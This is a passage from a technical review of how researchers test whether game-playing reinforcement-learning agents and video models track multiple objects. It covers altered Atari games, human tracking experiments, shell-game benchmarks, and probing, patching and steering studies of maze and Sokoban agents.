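These drops do not all have the same cause. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but agents tend to earn their points by punching monkeys. Without monkeys, they lose their main source of reward, so a score of zero is weak evidence of how well they tracked the monkeys before.

The human results are also weaker evidence than they appear. Everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes with the original, so practice may account for some of the improvement. An instruction page reproduced in the paper also warns Freeway players that all the cars will be standing still, and the agents had no such warning.

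Pong is one of the least convincing cases. People scored −15.2 in the normal game and −12.2 in the altered one, but the confidence intervals (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6) overlap widely. These beginners lost badly in both versions. In the altered game they scored only slightly higher than most of the agents and far lower than IMPALA. The 2024 paper reports similar scores for people, −13.7 in the normal game and −12.2 in the altered one. The agents trained directly on the frozen-opponent version are better evidence that it is playable.

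### Agents that see only the objects

If an agent relies on the wrong object, changing how it receives the objects might help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a method called OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking). A program finds the objects and removes the rest of the picture before the frame reaches an ordinary convolutional network, which has no attention weights despite the method's name.

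The researchers compared four kinds of mask. Object masks keep each object's appearance and black out the background. Binary masks replace every object with a white box. Class masks give all objects of one type the same shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. Another agent received a list of the objects' properties, called a semantic vector, instead of an image. All of these agents, and one trained on ordinary pixels, learned with PPO on normal Pong and scored a perfect 21 there.

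| Input | Frozen opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | −4.4 | not tested |
| Object masks | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 21 |
| Semantic vector | −21 | −20.9 |

The agents with masks had seen the opponent throughout training but still won every point when it disappeared, so they must get the information they need from the ball. This is better evidence than the success of the repaired SCoBots, which never received the opponent as input.

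The frozen opponent still misled three mask agents and lowered their scores, although an opponent that stops moving should be easier to beat. Hiding the opponent did not lower their scores. These agents most likely use the ball and also respond to the opponent. If so, they are better candidates for tracking two objects than the original pixel agents, whose maps marked the same objects. However, training runs apparently differed, since the intervals for binary masks and planes range from about −2 to 20.

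According to Blüml and colleagues, the benefit arises because the masks emphasise objects and the convolutional network is biased towards information that is close together on the screen. Since the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, both influences should make it easier to learn from the ball than from a paddle on the far side. The results fit this account. The pixel agent, which had a convolutional network without masks, failed, and so did the semantic-vector agent, which had objects without a picture. But the masks may also have helped simply by making the small ball easier to detect.

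The later HackAtari study also found a large benefit from masking. Agents with object masks and agents with binary masks both scored 12 against the frozen opponent, while the pixel agent scored −15. Object-mask agents had scored 20 in the OCCAM tests. Their score may be lower in the later study because it randomly repeated some of the agents' actions during testing.

But masks and object lists do not always solve the problem. The agents with object masks and binary masks scored 0 when all the cars in Freeway stood still. SCoBots lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games that people played, but did much worse in some of the others.

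In Ms. Pac-Man, removing the maze from the picture raised the average score from 3,174 for the pixel agent to between 4,549 and 7,188 for the mask agents. An agent can evidently play this game well from the objects alone. But the experiment did not alter any ghosts, so it does not show how many of them the agent used.

### When the screen itself is unfamiliar

An agent that tracks the ball might still fail in an altered game because the screen is unlike anything in its training. A Pong network, for example, is trained only on screens with two paddles. If one paddle is hidden, the network's activations may take values that its later layers were not trained on, and its choices could become useless.

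This happened in Breakout, where the PPO agent's score dropped from 391 to 4 when the ball and paddle turned red. The agent can't have been copying an opponent instead of following the ball, because Breakout has no opponent. Only the objects' colour changed, not their positions or movements. Hiding a paddle in Pong might also disrupt an agent's play just by changing how the screen looks.

Blüml and colleagues say that earlier tests made games harder, so an agent's failure might only mean that it adapted poorly. Their own variations mostly simplify the games, and tests with human players confirm that most are no harder for a person. They argue that an agent that had learned what the game requires should cope with them too.

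This answers the objection that the altered games are too difficult, but not the objection that their screens are unfamiliar, because a game can be easier for people and still produce images that disrupt a network. The reply supports the conclusion that these agents generalise much less well than people do, but it doesn't show which object an agent was using before the change.

Freezing the opponent is a fairer test than hiding it, since both paddles and the ball keep their usual appearance. But it still creates unusual combinations of positions. If the opponent stops at a height of 70 pixels and the ball arrives at 150, the gap is 80 pixels, twenty times the typical gap of 4 pixels in normal play.

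Three findings together make it very likely that Pong agents use the shortcut of relying on the opponent. The opponent's position predicts the ball's almost perfectly, a SCoBot's decision tree compared the two paddles, and most agents failed under two different alterations. Unless the strange screen itself caused the failures, they also count against the redundancy described earlier, in which either object alone would be enough.

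### Separating the ball from the opponent

An agent that needs to see the opponent may still use the ball. Suppose it moves its paddle to a weighted average of the opponent's height and the ball's height. In normal play both are at 150, so the weights make no difference. In the altered game the opponent stays at 70 while the ball arrives at 150, so the paddle's position depends on the weights.

| Weight on the ball | Weight on the opponent | Where the paddle goes | Distance from the ball |
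|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 150 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 134 | 16 |
| 50% | 50% | 110 | 40 |
| 0% | 100% | 70 | 80 |

The paddle reaches only 8 pixels above and below its centre. The agent that gives the ball 80 per cent of the weight misses it, and so does the agent that ignores the ball. Both would lose the point, so we can't tell them apart by a poor score.

In the frozen-opponent game, the position of the agent's paddle when the ball arrives could show whether the agent relies on the ball, the opponent or both. A researcher could compare the paddle's height with the heights of the other two. If the paddle consistently matches the opponent's height, the agent is following the opponent. If it lies between the ball and the opponent, the agent uses both. If it matches neither, the unfamiliar screen may have disrupted the network.

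When agents were trained on the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level. As Delfosse and colleagues recount, when di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agents ran to the end of the level without collecting it. The agents still moved skilfully, so they were pursuing the wrong target rather than simply being confused by the change. A Pong agent that lined up neatly with a frozen opponent would provide the same kind of evidence.

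A more precise test would compare copies of a single moment, as in the example of the two ghosts at a junction. In one copy, the researcher would move only the opponent, placing it at a misleading height. In another, the researcher would move only the ball. Researchers can already move the opponent by changing memory cell 21.

The researcher can also shift the opponent by only a few pixels. Because the opponent lags slightly behind the ball in normal play, the altered frames should resemble ones the network saw in training. If the agent's policy still changes with the opponent's position, unfamiliar input is no longer a good explanation for the change. Moving a displayed digit by the same amount would provide a comparison, much as recolouring the score display did in Breakout.

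Hiding the ball while leaving the opponent visible would also test the shortcut. An agent that judges the ball's height only from the opponent should still return many balls, while one that uses both the ball and the opponent should do much worse, though a failure could again be due to the unfamiliar screen. The Pong variations listed in the 2025 study do not include a hidden ball. The same tests would be useful in two-ball Pong, where the opponent follows ball 1, so an agent could track the opponent instead of that ball.

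For Ms. Pac-Man, HackAtari includes options that freeze one ghost while the others move, but the 2025 study tested only changes to the maze. If an agent used one ghost to predict the rest, freezing that ghost should make the agent collide with the other three. Freezing a different ghost should cause fewer such collisions.

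## Telling several targets at once from one target at a time

Freezing or hiding one object can show that an agent depends on it, but not whether the agent uses it together with another object or switches between the two several times a second. Psychologists' experiments can estimate how many objects a person tracks, but that number alone does not show whether the person tracks them simultaneously.

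### Ten plus signs and up to five targets

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical plus signs. One to five of the signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a square in the centre. When one of the signs briefly turned into a solid square, the students had to press a key if it was a target.

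Since the signs looked the same, students could tell a target from the other signs, called distractors, only by its unbroken path from the start. The program kept the signs far enough apart that no path was ambiguous. It never showed more targets than distractors, because a student could then have followed the distractors instead. With five targets, the students still responded correctly to 85.6 per cent of the target flashes.

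The number of objects people can track depends on speed. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, showed people sixteen circles and let them adjust the speed until they could only just follow a given number. The maximum speed fell with each added target, by 30 per cent from one to two, and the trend reached a speed of zero at about eight. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* reviews earlier work and gives a similar range, from eight or nine slow targets to a single fast one. Testing an agent at one speed would therefore show little about its limit.

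### From correct answers to a number of targets

Alvarez and Franconeri checked their participants' settings by turning one circle red at the end of each trial and asking whether it had been a target. It was a target half the time, so participants who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time, however many targets there were.

Suppose a participant tracks K of the N targets, always recognises those, and says "target" with probability g for any other circle. Let H be the share of targets that the participant calls targets, and F the share of distractors that the participant wrongly calls targets. Then

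H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g and F = g, so K = N(H − F)/(1 − F)

With four targets, H at 80 per cent and F at 20 per cent, K is 4 × 0.6/0.8 = 3. The participant tracked three targets and sometimes guessed right about the fourth.

In other experiments, participants pick out all the targets at the end. For these, *Impaired multiple object tracking in children with chromosome 22q11.2 deletion syndrome* uses the formula k = (nc − t²)/(n + c − 2t), where t is the number of targets and c the number of correct choices. The paper describes n as the number of distractors, but the correction for guessing works only if n counts every object. With ten objects, four targets and an average of 2.5 correct choices, k is (25 − 16)/4.5 = 2. If participants only guess, they average 1.6 correct choices and k is 0.

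Both formulas treat each target as either tracked or lost, although a person may have a rough idea of where all of them are. They also leave out timing, so someone who checks three targets in quick rotation and never loses one gets the same score as someone who follows all three at once.

### Parallel tracking or fast switching

Pylyshyn and Storm described how such a rotation could work. The person remembers where each target was, moves attention to one remembered place, takes the nearest object to be the target, stores its new position and repeats this for the next target. This fails when a distractor is now closer to the remembered place than the target is.

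Their second experiment made such mistakes likely. Four targets and four distractors moved at an average of 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second and changed direction every 100 to 150 milliseconds, and each target always had another object within 1.5 degrees. The researchers simulated the rotation strategy on the same animations. The simulation identified 39.8 per cent of target flashes when attention took 20 milliseconds to cross one degree, and 30.6 per cent when attention jumped instantly but stayed 100 milliseconds on each target. The eleven students identified 87.1 per cent.

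The students might instead have tracked only some of the targets and guessed about the rest. They had three possible answers, because the flash could fall on a target, a distractor or an empty place, so a guess would be right a third of the time. If they tracked t of the four targets, their expected accuracy would be

0.979ᵗ × t/4 + 0.333 × (4 − t)/4

where 0.979 is the accuracy with a single target in the first experiment. This gives 49.4 per cent for one tracked target, 64.6 for two and 78.6 for three, all significantly below what the students achieved.

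These results are strong evidence against slow switching. With 100 milliseconds per target, 400 milliseconds pass between visits to the same target. An object moving at the average speed covers about 3 degrees in that time, at least twice the distance to its nearest neighbour. Faster switching would lose fewer targets. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* describes a model that updates only one location at a time and reproduces how errors rose with the number of targets in the 1988 experiment.

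*Splitting attention reduces temporal resolution from 7 Hz for tracking one object* (Holcombe and Chen, 2012) gives more direct support for switching. Holcombe and Chen varied how soon a distractor moved into the place a target had just left. People could track one target when this happened up to about 7 times a second, but the limit fell to about 4 times a second with two targets and 2.6 with three. If a single focus of attention divided its time equally among the targets, the limits would be 3.5 for two and 2.3 for three, close to the measured limits. At high speeds, people tracking two targets would have done better to ignore one of them.

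*Attending to Moving Objects* (Holcombe, 2023), however, concludes that each half of the visual field has its own tracking limit, which would be surprising if one focus served the whole screen. The dispute is still open, partly because researchers cannot return a person to an earlier moment and move one dot, as an emulator lets them do with a game agent.

### One game agent and many video models

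In *Psychlab* (2018), Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues gave the human task to a reinforcement-learning agent called UNREAL, which combines a convolutional network with an LSTM. The agent stood in a simulated room in front of a screen showing identical moving circles. Some circles, the targets, briefly changed colour at the start. One circle changed colour at the end, and the agent earned a reward for correctly indicating whether it was a target. It performed at chance in every setting, while most people can track four or five objects.

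UNREAL's failure probably had little to do with the number of targets. The agent also failed to judge the overall direction of moving dots or to notice a change between two displays. But it was almost perfect at finding a target in a still display, and its reaction time did not depend on how many items the display contained. Leibo and colleagues conclude that it had difficulty learning to combine information over time. They suggest that a series of easier tasks, like those used to train monkeys, might have helped it learn the moving-dot task.

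No one appears to have given the human tracking task to a game agent with attention modules. Most recent tests use models that answer questions about videos. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) uses videos in which a ball disappears under one of three identical cups and the cups swap places five times. The model then has to say where the ball is. A second version uses face-down cards. All the existing models they tested, including Gemini-3-Pro, scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Most were nearly perfect without swaps, but a single swap lowered their accuracy sharply.

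The design matters because models can answer questions about easier videos without tracking the objects. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80 per cent on an existing set of real cup games. Its score fell to 31 per cent when Liu and Lee kept only the videos with three cups, at least one swap and no visual giveaways, such as transparent or distinctive cups.

The newest closed models have since solved the task. In *Ask About the Right Moment* (October 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 scored 94 per cent on cups and 96 per cent on cards, and that GPT-6.1 scored 100 per cent on both. GPT-6.1 also answered 92.5 per cent of the real cup games correctly, and 91.3 per cent when the researchers mirrored the videos, so it had probably not memorised the answers. Open models from eight families remained near chance.

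Yang and colleagues also gave an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a separate program that tracks each cup. The model had to identify the right cup just after the ball was hidden, then answer from a written description of where that cup ended up. It got every computer-generated cup game right, but only 51.4 per cent of the real ones. When it received the same description together with the shuffled video, its accuracy on the computer-generated games fell to 38 per cent, because it relied on its own faulty reading of the video rather than the correct position in the description.

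A shell game has only one target, so even a perfect score does not show that a model can follow two. Two earlier tests of neural networks also use a single target. *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (2021) tests whether networks can follow one object among distractors, and in *Tracking objects that change in appearance with phase synchrony* (2024) the target changes appearance as it moves.

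Some questions in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026), by Yu, Ma and colleagues, involve several moving objects, such as which basketball player attempted which shots. People scored 90.5 per cent on the 1,500 questions, while the best model tested, Gemini-3.1 Pro, scored about 44 per cent. The model answered a selection of simple tasks almost perfectly when given a written account of the events, so its main difficulty was seeing the events in the video. But a model could answer the basketball question by handling one shot at a time, so a correct answer would not show that it tracked several players at once.

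*STORM* (2026) trains a model to write the paths of several objects that match a description. For 64 frames, the model took 19.7 seconds with one target and 143.3 seconds with eight, because it writes the paths piece by piece. It rarely confused one object with another, but the published timings do not measure how well it follows identical targets among identical distractors.

### A protocol for a game agent

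A researcher could adapt the experimental design used with people to a small game in which the agent collects targets and avoids distractors. Each step in the table rules out a different explanation for the agent's success.

| Step | What the researcher does | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical objects | Marks the targets briefly, then makes all objects look alike and sends each along its own random path | Recognising targets by their looks, predicting one from another, or replaying a memorised sequence |
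| More targets | Raises the number of targets to half the objects, at several speeds | Following a single target, for which K would never exceed 1 |
| Brief disappearance | Hides all the objects for half a second while they continue in straight lines | Relying only on what is visible in the last few frames |
| Swapped positions | Lets a target and a distractor change places in full view | Remembering where the targets started, or reacting to fixed places |

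If some targets are worth more than others, swapping two targets also tests whether the agent keeps track of which is which. People may find this harder than tracking positions alone, since Holcombe reports that they can update more positions than features such as colours and shapes.

The objects must not move so fast that their paths become ambiguous. Liu and Lee require that, from one frame to the next, each object move less than half the smallest distance between any two objects. If an agent sees a new frame 15 times a second and the objects stay at least 12 pixels apart, each object must move less than 90 pixels a second.

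An agent limited to a four-frame stack, like Manchin and colleagues' agent, would fail the first step whatever it attends to, because the marking disappears from its input after about a quarter of a second. A test for such agents has to keep the targets visibly different from the distractors throughout. Mott and colleagues' agent has recurrent memory and could in principle pass all four steps.

Liu and Lee also show why memory matters when objects look alike. Assuming a widely held conjecture about computational complexity, they prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track five or more identical objects through a video of any length unless it can write down intermediate results. A recurrent agent can store its results after every frame, so this limit doesn't directly apply to it. If the objects look different from one another, the agent can find them again in each frame.

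None of the four steps rules out the possibility that the agent switches quickly between targets. To rule this out, the researcher has to compare altered copies of the same moment in the game.

### Two bombs and three lanes

The following game and its numbers are invented. A ship stands in the middle of three lanes. Two identical bombs, A and B, are about to land, and the ship has time for one action: move left, stay or move right. Each bomb falls in a random lane, and A is slightly lower than B. In the test, A is in the left lane and B is in the right, so the ship should stay.

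The researcher makes four copies of this moment and leaves one unchanged. In the other three, they move bomb A, bomb B or both to the middle lane, keeping each bomb at its original height. They make the change in every frame of the agent's stack, so that the moved bombs appear to have been falling in that lane.

An agent that uses both positions stays with a probability of 0.90 and gives the other two actions 0.05 each. When A moves to the middle, only the left lane is safe, and "left" gets 0.90. The change in the agent's policy is half the sum of the absolute differences across the three actions, or (0.85 + 0.85 + 0)/2 = 0.85. An agent that uses only A gives 0.04 to A's lane and 0.48 to each of the others, so moving A changes its policy by 0.44 and moving B does not change it.

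| What the agent uses | Neither moves | A moves | B moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positions | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only the nearer bomb, A | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| One bomb at a time, in a frame when it uses A | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| One bomb at a time, in a frame when it uses B | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| The average position of the two | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

In a single frame, the switching agent can look exactly like one that uses only the nearer bomb, so the researcher has to repeat the test at many moments. The researcher also has to keep the results separate, because averaging over equal numbers of both kinds of frame gives the switching agent a change of 0.22 for both A and B, which makes both bombs appear to matter.

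Moving both bombs at once exposes an agent that uses their average position. The average is the middle lane both before and after the move, so the agent stays where it is and both bombs hit it. Moving one bomb at a time would not reveal this mistake.

The agent's score would not show this clearly either. If every agent makes the best use of what it knows, an agent that uses both positions always survives. The averaging agent dies only when both bombs fall in the middle lane, so it survives eight rounds out of nine (89 per cent). An agent that ignores B survives 67 per cent of rounds, because the bombs fall in different lanes two-thirds of the time and the agent then runs into B half the time.

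### Moments when both targets matter

This test works only because a single action has to avoid both bombs. If B landed a second after A, the agent would have about fifteen more decisions in which to avoid it. Moving B should then have no effect on the current action, even if the agent knew exactly where B was. The two-ball trials of Beylier and colleagues have a similar limitation, since the agent could hit only one ball and lost nothing by ignoring the other.

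In an existing game, a researcher can use the emulator to find suitable moments. The researcher tries every action from each altered copy, then plays on for a second or two to see which actions avoid a loss. The test should include only moments when moving A alone changes the best action and moving B alone also changes it. Many moments in Ms. Pac-Man would probably fail this requirement, because one ghost is close and the others are too far away to matter.

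Researchers need two versions of the test for an agent with an LSTM. Suppose the agent takes in A's position in one frame and B's in the next, but remembers both and uses both to choose every action. If the researcher moves B only in the newest frame, while the agent is taking in A, its action won't change. The agent will seem to have no information about B, even though it is using B's remembered position.

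In the second version, the researcher rewinds the game about a second and replays it with B in its new lane throughout. An agent that remembers both positions responds to B in every frame, while one that switches and forgets still responds only in the frames when it uses B. An agent that fails the first version and passes the second is therefore tracking both bombs.

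## Reading and editing object information inside the network

Moving a bomb in the game can show that an agent's action depends on the bomb, but not where the network stores the bomb's position. Researchers can search the activations for that position to find out whether the network encodes it. They can then edit those activations while the screen stays the same, which can show whether the network uses the position.

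### What probes recover from Atari frames

A researcher trains a probe on the activations of a trained network while keeping the network's weights fixed. Suppose the last hidden layer has 256 units and the probe must predict the pink ghost's horizontal coordinate. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 256 activations for each possible coordinate and picks the coordinate with the highest sum. Anand and colleagues trained such probes on 35,000 frames per game and tested them on 10,000 others, taking the correct answers from the console's memory.

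They mainly compared encoders, networks that turn a frame into a list of numbers but don't choose actions. Their own encoder, ST-DIM, learned without rewards to recognise which screen patches belong to consecutive frames. The table gives average probe scores over 22 games, using frames from a trained agent's play. The last column gives the scores of an encoder trained directly on the right answers, which serve as a rough upper limit.

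| What the probe reads | Always guessing the most common answer | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls and missiles | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| The player's position | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Other objects, such as ghosts | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Score, clock and lives | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A score of 0.5 would be impressive for a ball but would mean very little for ghosts, since a network that has learned nothing reaches 0.47 for objects of that kind.

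Averages can also hide large differences between objects. In Boxing, one of the rival encoders scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.15 and 0.04 for the opponent's two coordinates. Even separate scores for each ghost would not show that a network encodes them at the same time. If probes read the red ghost correctly in 70 per cent of frames and the pink ghost in 70 per cent, they could read both correctly in anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent of frames. A study of simultaneous tracking should therefore report how often the probes read every object correctly in the same frame.

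Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO, and the probes scored lower than they did on untrained networks in 20 of the 22 games. The average probe score was 0.27 for the agents and 0.38 for the untrained networks. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's score was 0.26 and the untrained network's was 0.34. In Pong, the agent won with a perfect 21 points, yet probes on its activations scored 0.09.

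These agents may have discarded exact positions that they didn't need. The scoring also treats each coordinate as a separate answer, so a near miss counts as an error. A Pong agent that represents the ball's height to within two pixels can easily return the ball with a 16-pixel paddle, but a probe that is always two pixels off scores zero. Anand and colleagues call the agent results preliminary, but the results are a reason to distrust low probe scores, at least for agents that play well.

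### Readable but unused

A probe can read an object's position from the network even when that position doesn't affect the agent's action. For example, the next layer may have a weight of zero on the unit that holds the position. The probe still finds the position because its weights are trained separately.

A probe may also compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. To guard against this, researchers usually keep the probe small and train an identical one on the raw screen or on an untrained network. Only the improvement over the second probe counts as evidence that training the network added something.

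Probes for objects that move together need a further control. In normal Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle moves with the ball, so a probe could predict the ball's height from activations that encode only the paddle. The researcher should test the probe on frames in which the two are at different heights. Probes for ghosts that respond to the same turn by Ms. Pac-Man need the same kind of control.

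### Copying and adding activations

Activation patching tests use by copying activations from one run of the network into another. The researcher runs the network on a first screen and stores its activations, then runs it on a second screen that differs in one respect. In a third run, the network receives the second screen again, but at one chosen layer the researcher replaces some activations with those stored from the first. The later layers compute as usual. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the effect of patching layer ℓ as

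AcP(ℓ) = M(aℓ ← a_clean) − M(a_corrupt)

where M is any number computed from the output, such as the probability of going left. The first term comes from the patched run and the second from the unpatched one. Since the screen is the same in both, any difference must come from the replaced activations.

Steering changes the network's activations by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that should push the network towards representing something specific, such as "the ghost is on the left". The vector can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between the activations for two screens.

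Patching could test whether an agent keeps two objects separate. In the invented game with two bombs and three lanes, suppose bomb A is in the left lane and bomb B is in the right, so the ship stays in the middle. The researcher stores activations from another moment, when both bombs are in the middle lane, and copies into the current moment only those that seem to encode one bomb.

| Activations copied | Positions now encoded | Best action |
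|---|---|---|
| None | A left, B right | Stay |
| Those for A | A middle, B right | Move left |
| Those for B | A left, B middle | Move right |
| Those for both | Both in the middle | Move left or right |

If the ship moves left after the first patch and right after the second, the network stores the two positions separately and uses both. If it stored only their average, neither patch would change the ship's movement, because the average is the middle lane at both moments. The test depends on finding the right activations first, and it could miss a network that mixes the two positions in a form the researcher hasn't worked out.

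### A maze network with a movable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. During training the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right, and afterwards the agent sometimes ran to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

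About halfway through the network, one layer produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, called channels. Mini and colleagues compared these channels across mazes with the cheese in different places and found eleven with a bright spot that moved with the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

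The 11 per cent indicates how much the patch disturbs the network for reasons other than the cheese's position. The remaining gap is good evidence that the agent uses that position. A figure well below 100 per cent is unsurprising because two cheese positions can require the same next step, and the agent sometimes ignores the cheese.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along the direct route to the chosen square. For three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, this is the cube root of 0.432, or about 0.76.

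In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this measure averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven channels. These figures are typical probabilities for a single step, not success rates for a whole route. An agent with a typical step probability of 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3 per cent of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also represent the cheese's position in some other way.

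Steering vectors gave Mini and colleagues some evidence about how the network handles two goals at once. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, much as if the cheese were hidden. Another vector drew the agent more strongly to the top right corner. When they applied both edits together, both effects appeared. The two goals are therefore at least partly separate inside the network, but one is a fixed corner and the other, the cheese, doesn't move during a game.

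### Four boxes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes and four targets. The agent's network has three convolutional LSTM layers, the same kind of recurrent layer that Mott and colleagues used in their attention agent, and runs them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations per square.

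Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square, or "never" if it won't. This information isn't visible on the screen. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square and had 160 weights. These probes far outperformed ones trained on the raw board, even when those could also use the eight neighbouring squares.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the routes for several boxes grow at the same time during the computation before a single move. In one level, the agent assigns a box to one target, then switches it to another. Bush and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate patterns, so the examples don't show how often the agent works out several routes together.

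Steering provides stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In one set of levels, the agent had two routes to the boxes. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets and the fourth could take either of two routes. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level the long way. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with vectors of similar length from untrained probes as a control.

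| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, control | Box's route | Box's route, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely between sets of vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the layer 1 comparison for the box's route is weak. In layer 3, the edit changed one box's route in about four out of five levels while the agent still brought the other three boxes to their targets. This is the clearest sign so far that an agent can hold usable information about one object that a researcher can change without disrupting how the agent handles the others. However, the other three boxes were each only one push from their targets, and Bush and colleagues did not redirect two boxes in different ways at once.

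Information can be easier to read from one layer of a network but used more in another. In a second network, with nine layers that run once per move, probes for the boxes' routes were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits to layer 6 were much more successful. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan for the boxes but only layer 6 changes it.

### Two boxes that cross the same square

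In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another agent of the same design and read its plans without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and classed 59 as "path channels", which represent future moves. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

To test this classification, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current screen. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

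They also edited the channels in 10,000 game situations to make the agent take a different action that they had chosen. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on probes. For channels that represent the agent's own route, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, so adding a probe's vector partly changes activations that have no effect.

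A path channel refers to a square, not to a particular box. As long as the boxes' routes don't overlap, location is enough to tell the boxes apart. But if one box will soon move right through a square and another will later move down through it, the network needs to store two directions for the same square.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network uses separate short-term and long-term channels to store an earlier and a later move at the same square. Before the first box moves, the short-term "right" channel is active at the square, and the long-term "down" channel already holds the later move. The active "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel until the first box has passed, and then the long-term channel activates short-term "down". The same pattern appeared for three of the four directions, but not for "up".

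The network therefore holds plans for two boxes at once, even where their routes cross, and distinguishes the plans by when each move is due. That goes well beyond following one object. But Sokoban boxes move only when the agent pushes them, so it can deal with them one after another and find each one where it left it, which isn't possible with ghosts.

### Board games and robot instructions

In October 2026, two studies applied patching to larger models. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models by reinforcement learning to choose moves in tic-tac-toe. They selected 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. While the model processed one board, they took its activations at the point where it gives its answer and replaced them with those from the other board. When they patched layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other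 board's best move in 66 of the 100 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. Activations from an unrelated board produced that move in 12 cases. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

The comparison with the unrelated board rules out a general disturbance as the cause, but it does not show that the patch transferred the positions of the noughts and crosses. The patch is so close to the output that the activations may already contain the chosen move, and an unrelated board would usually supply a different move. The experiment locates the decision in the late layers but provides little evidence about how the model uses each square.

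Nagar and Tan also found information that probes could read but that had no apparent effect on the model's moves. In the middle layers, a probe could tell perfectly whose turn it was. Pushing the activations along the "turn" direction left the model's move unchanged, while random pushes of the same size disrupted it. Probes could also distinguish impossible boards from legal ones perfectly at every tested layer, yet the model responded to both with ordinary moves.

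Wulff and Cangelosi patched two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using robot tasks with altered instructions. Some alterations reversed a direction, such as changing "the left plate" to "the right plate". In GR00T, these reversals hardly changed the overall pattern of activations but had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement. A small change inside a network can have a large effect on its output if later layers depend on it. The study changed the instructions but not the camera images, so it does not show how many visible objects the models track.

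Patching every layer separately takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, but these estimates can be unreliable. Their correlation with the real effects was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. As with gradient saliency maps, a straight-line approximation can fail when the change is large.

### Strong Pong agents with weak world models

Some agents contain a world model, a network that predicts future observations from past ones and the agent's actions. The agent practises on these predictions as well as in the real game. Researchers can turn the predictions into pictures as another way to check what the agent has learned about each object.

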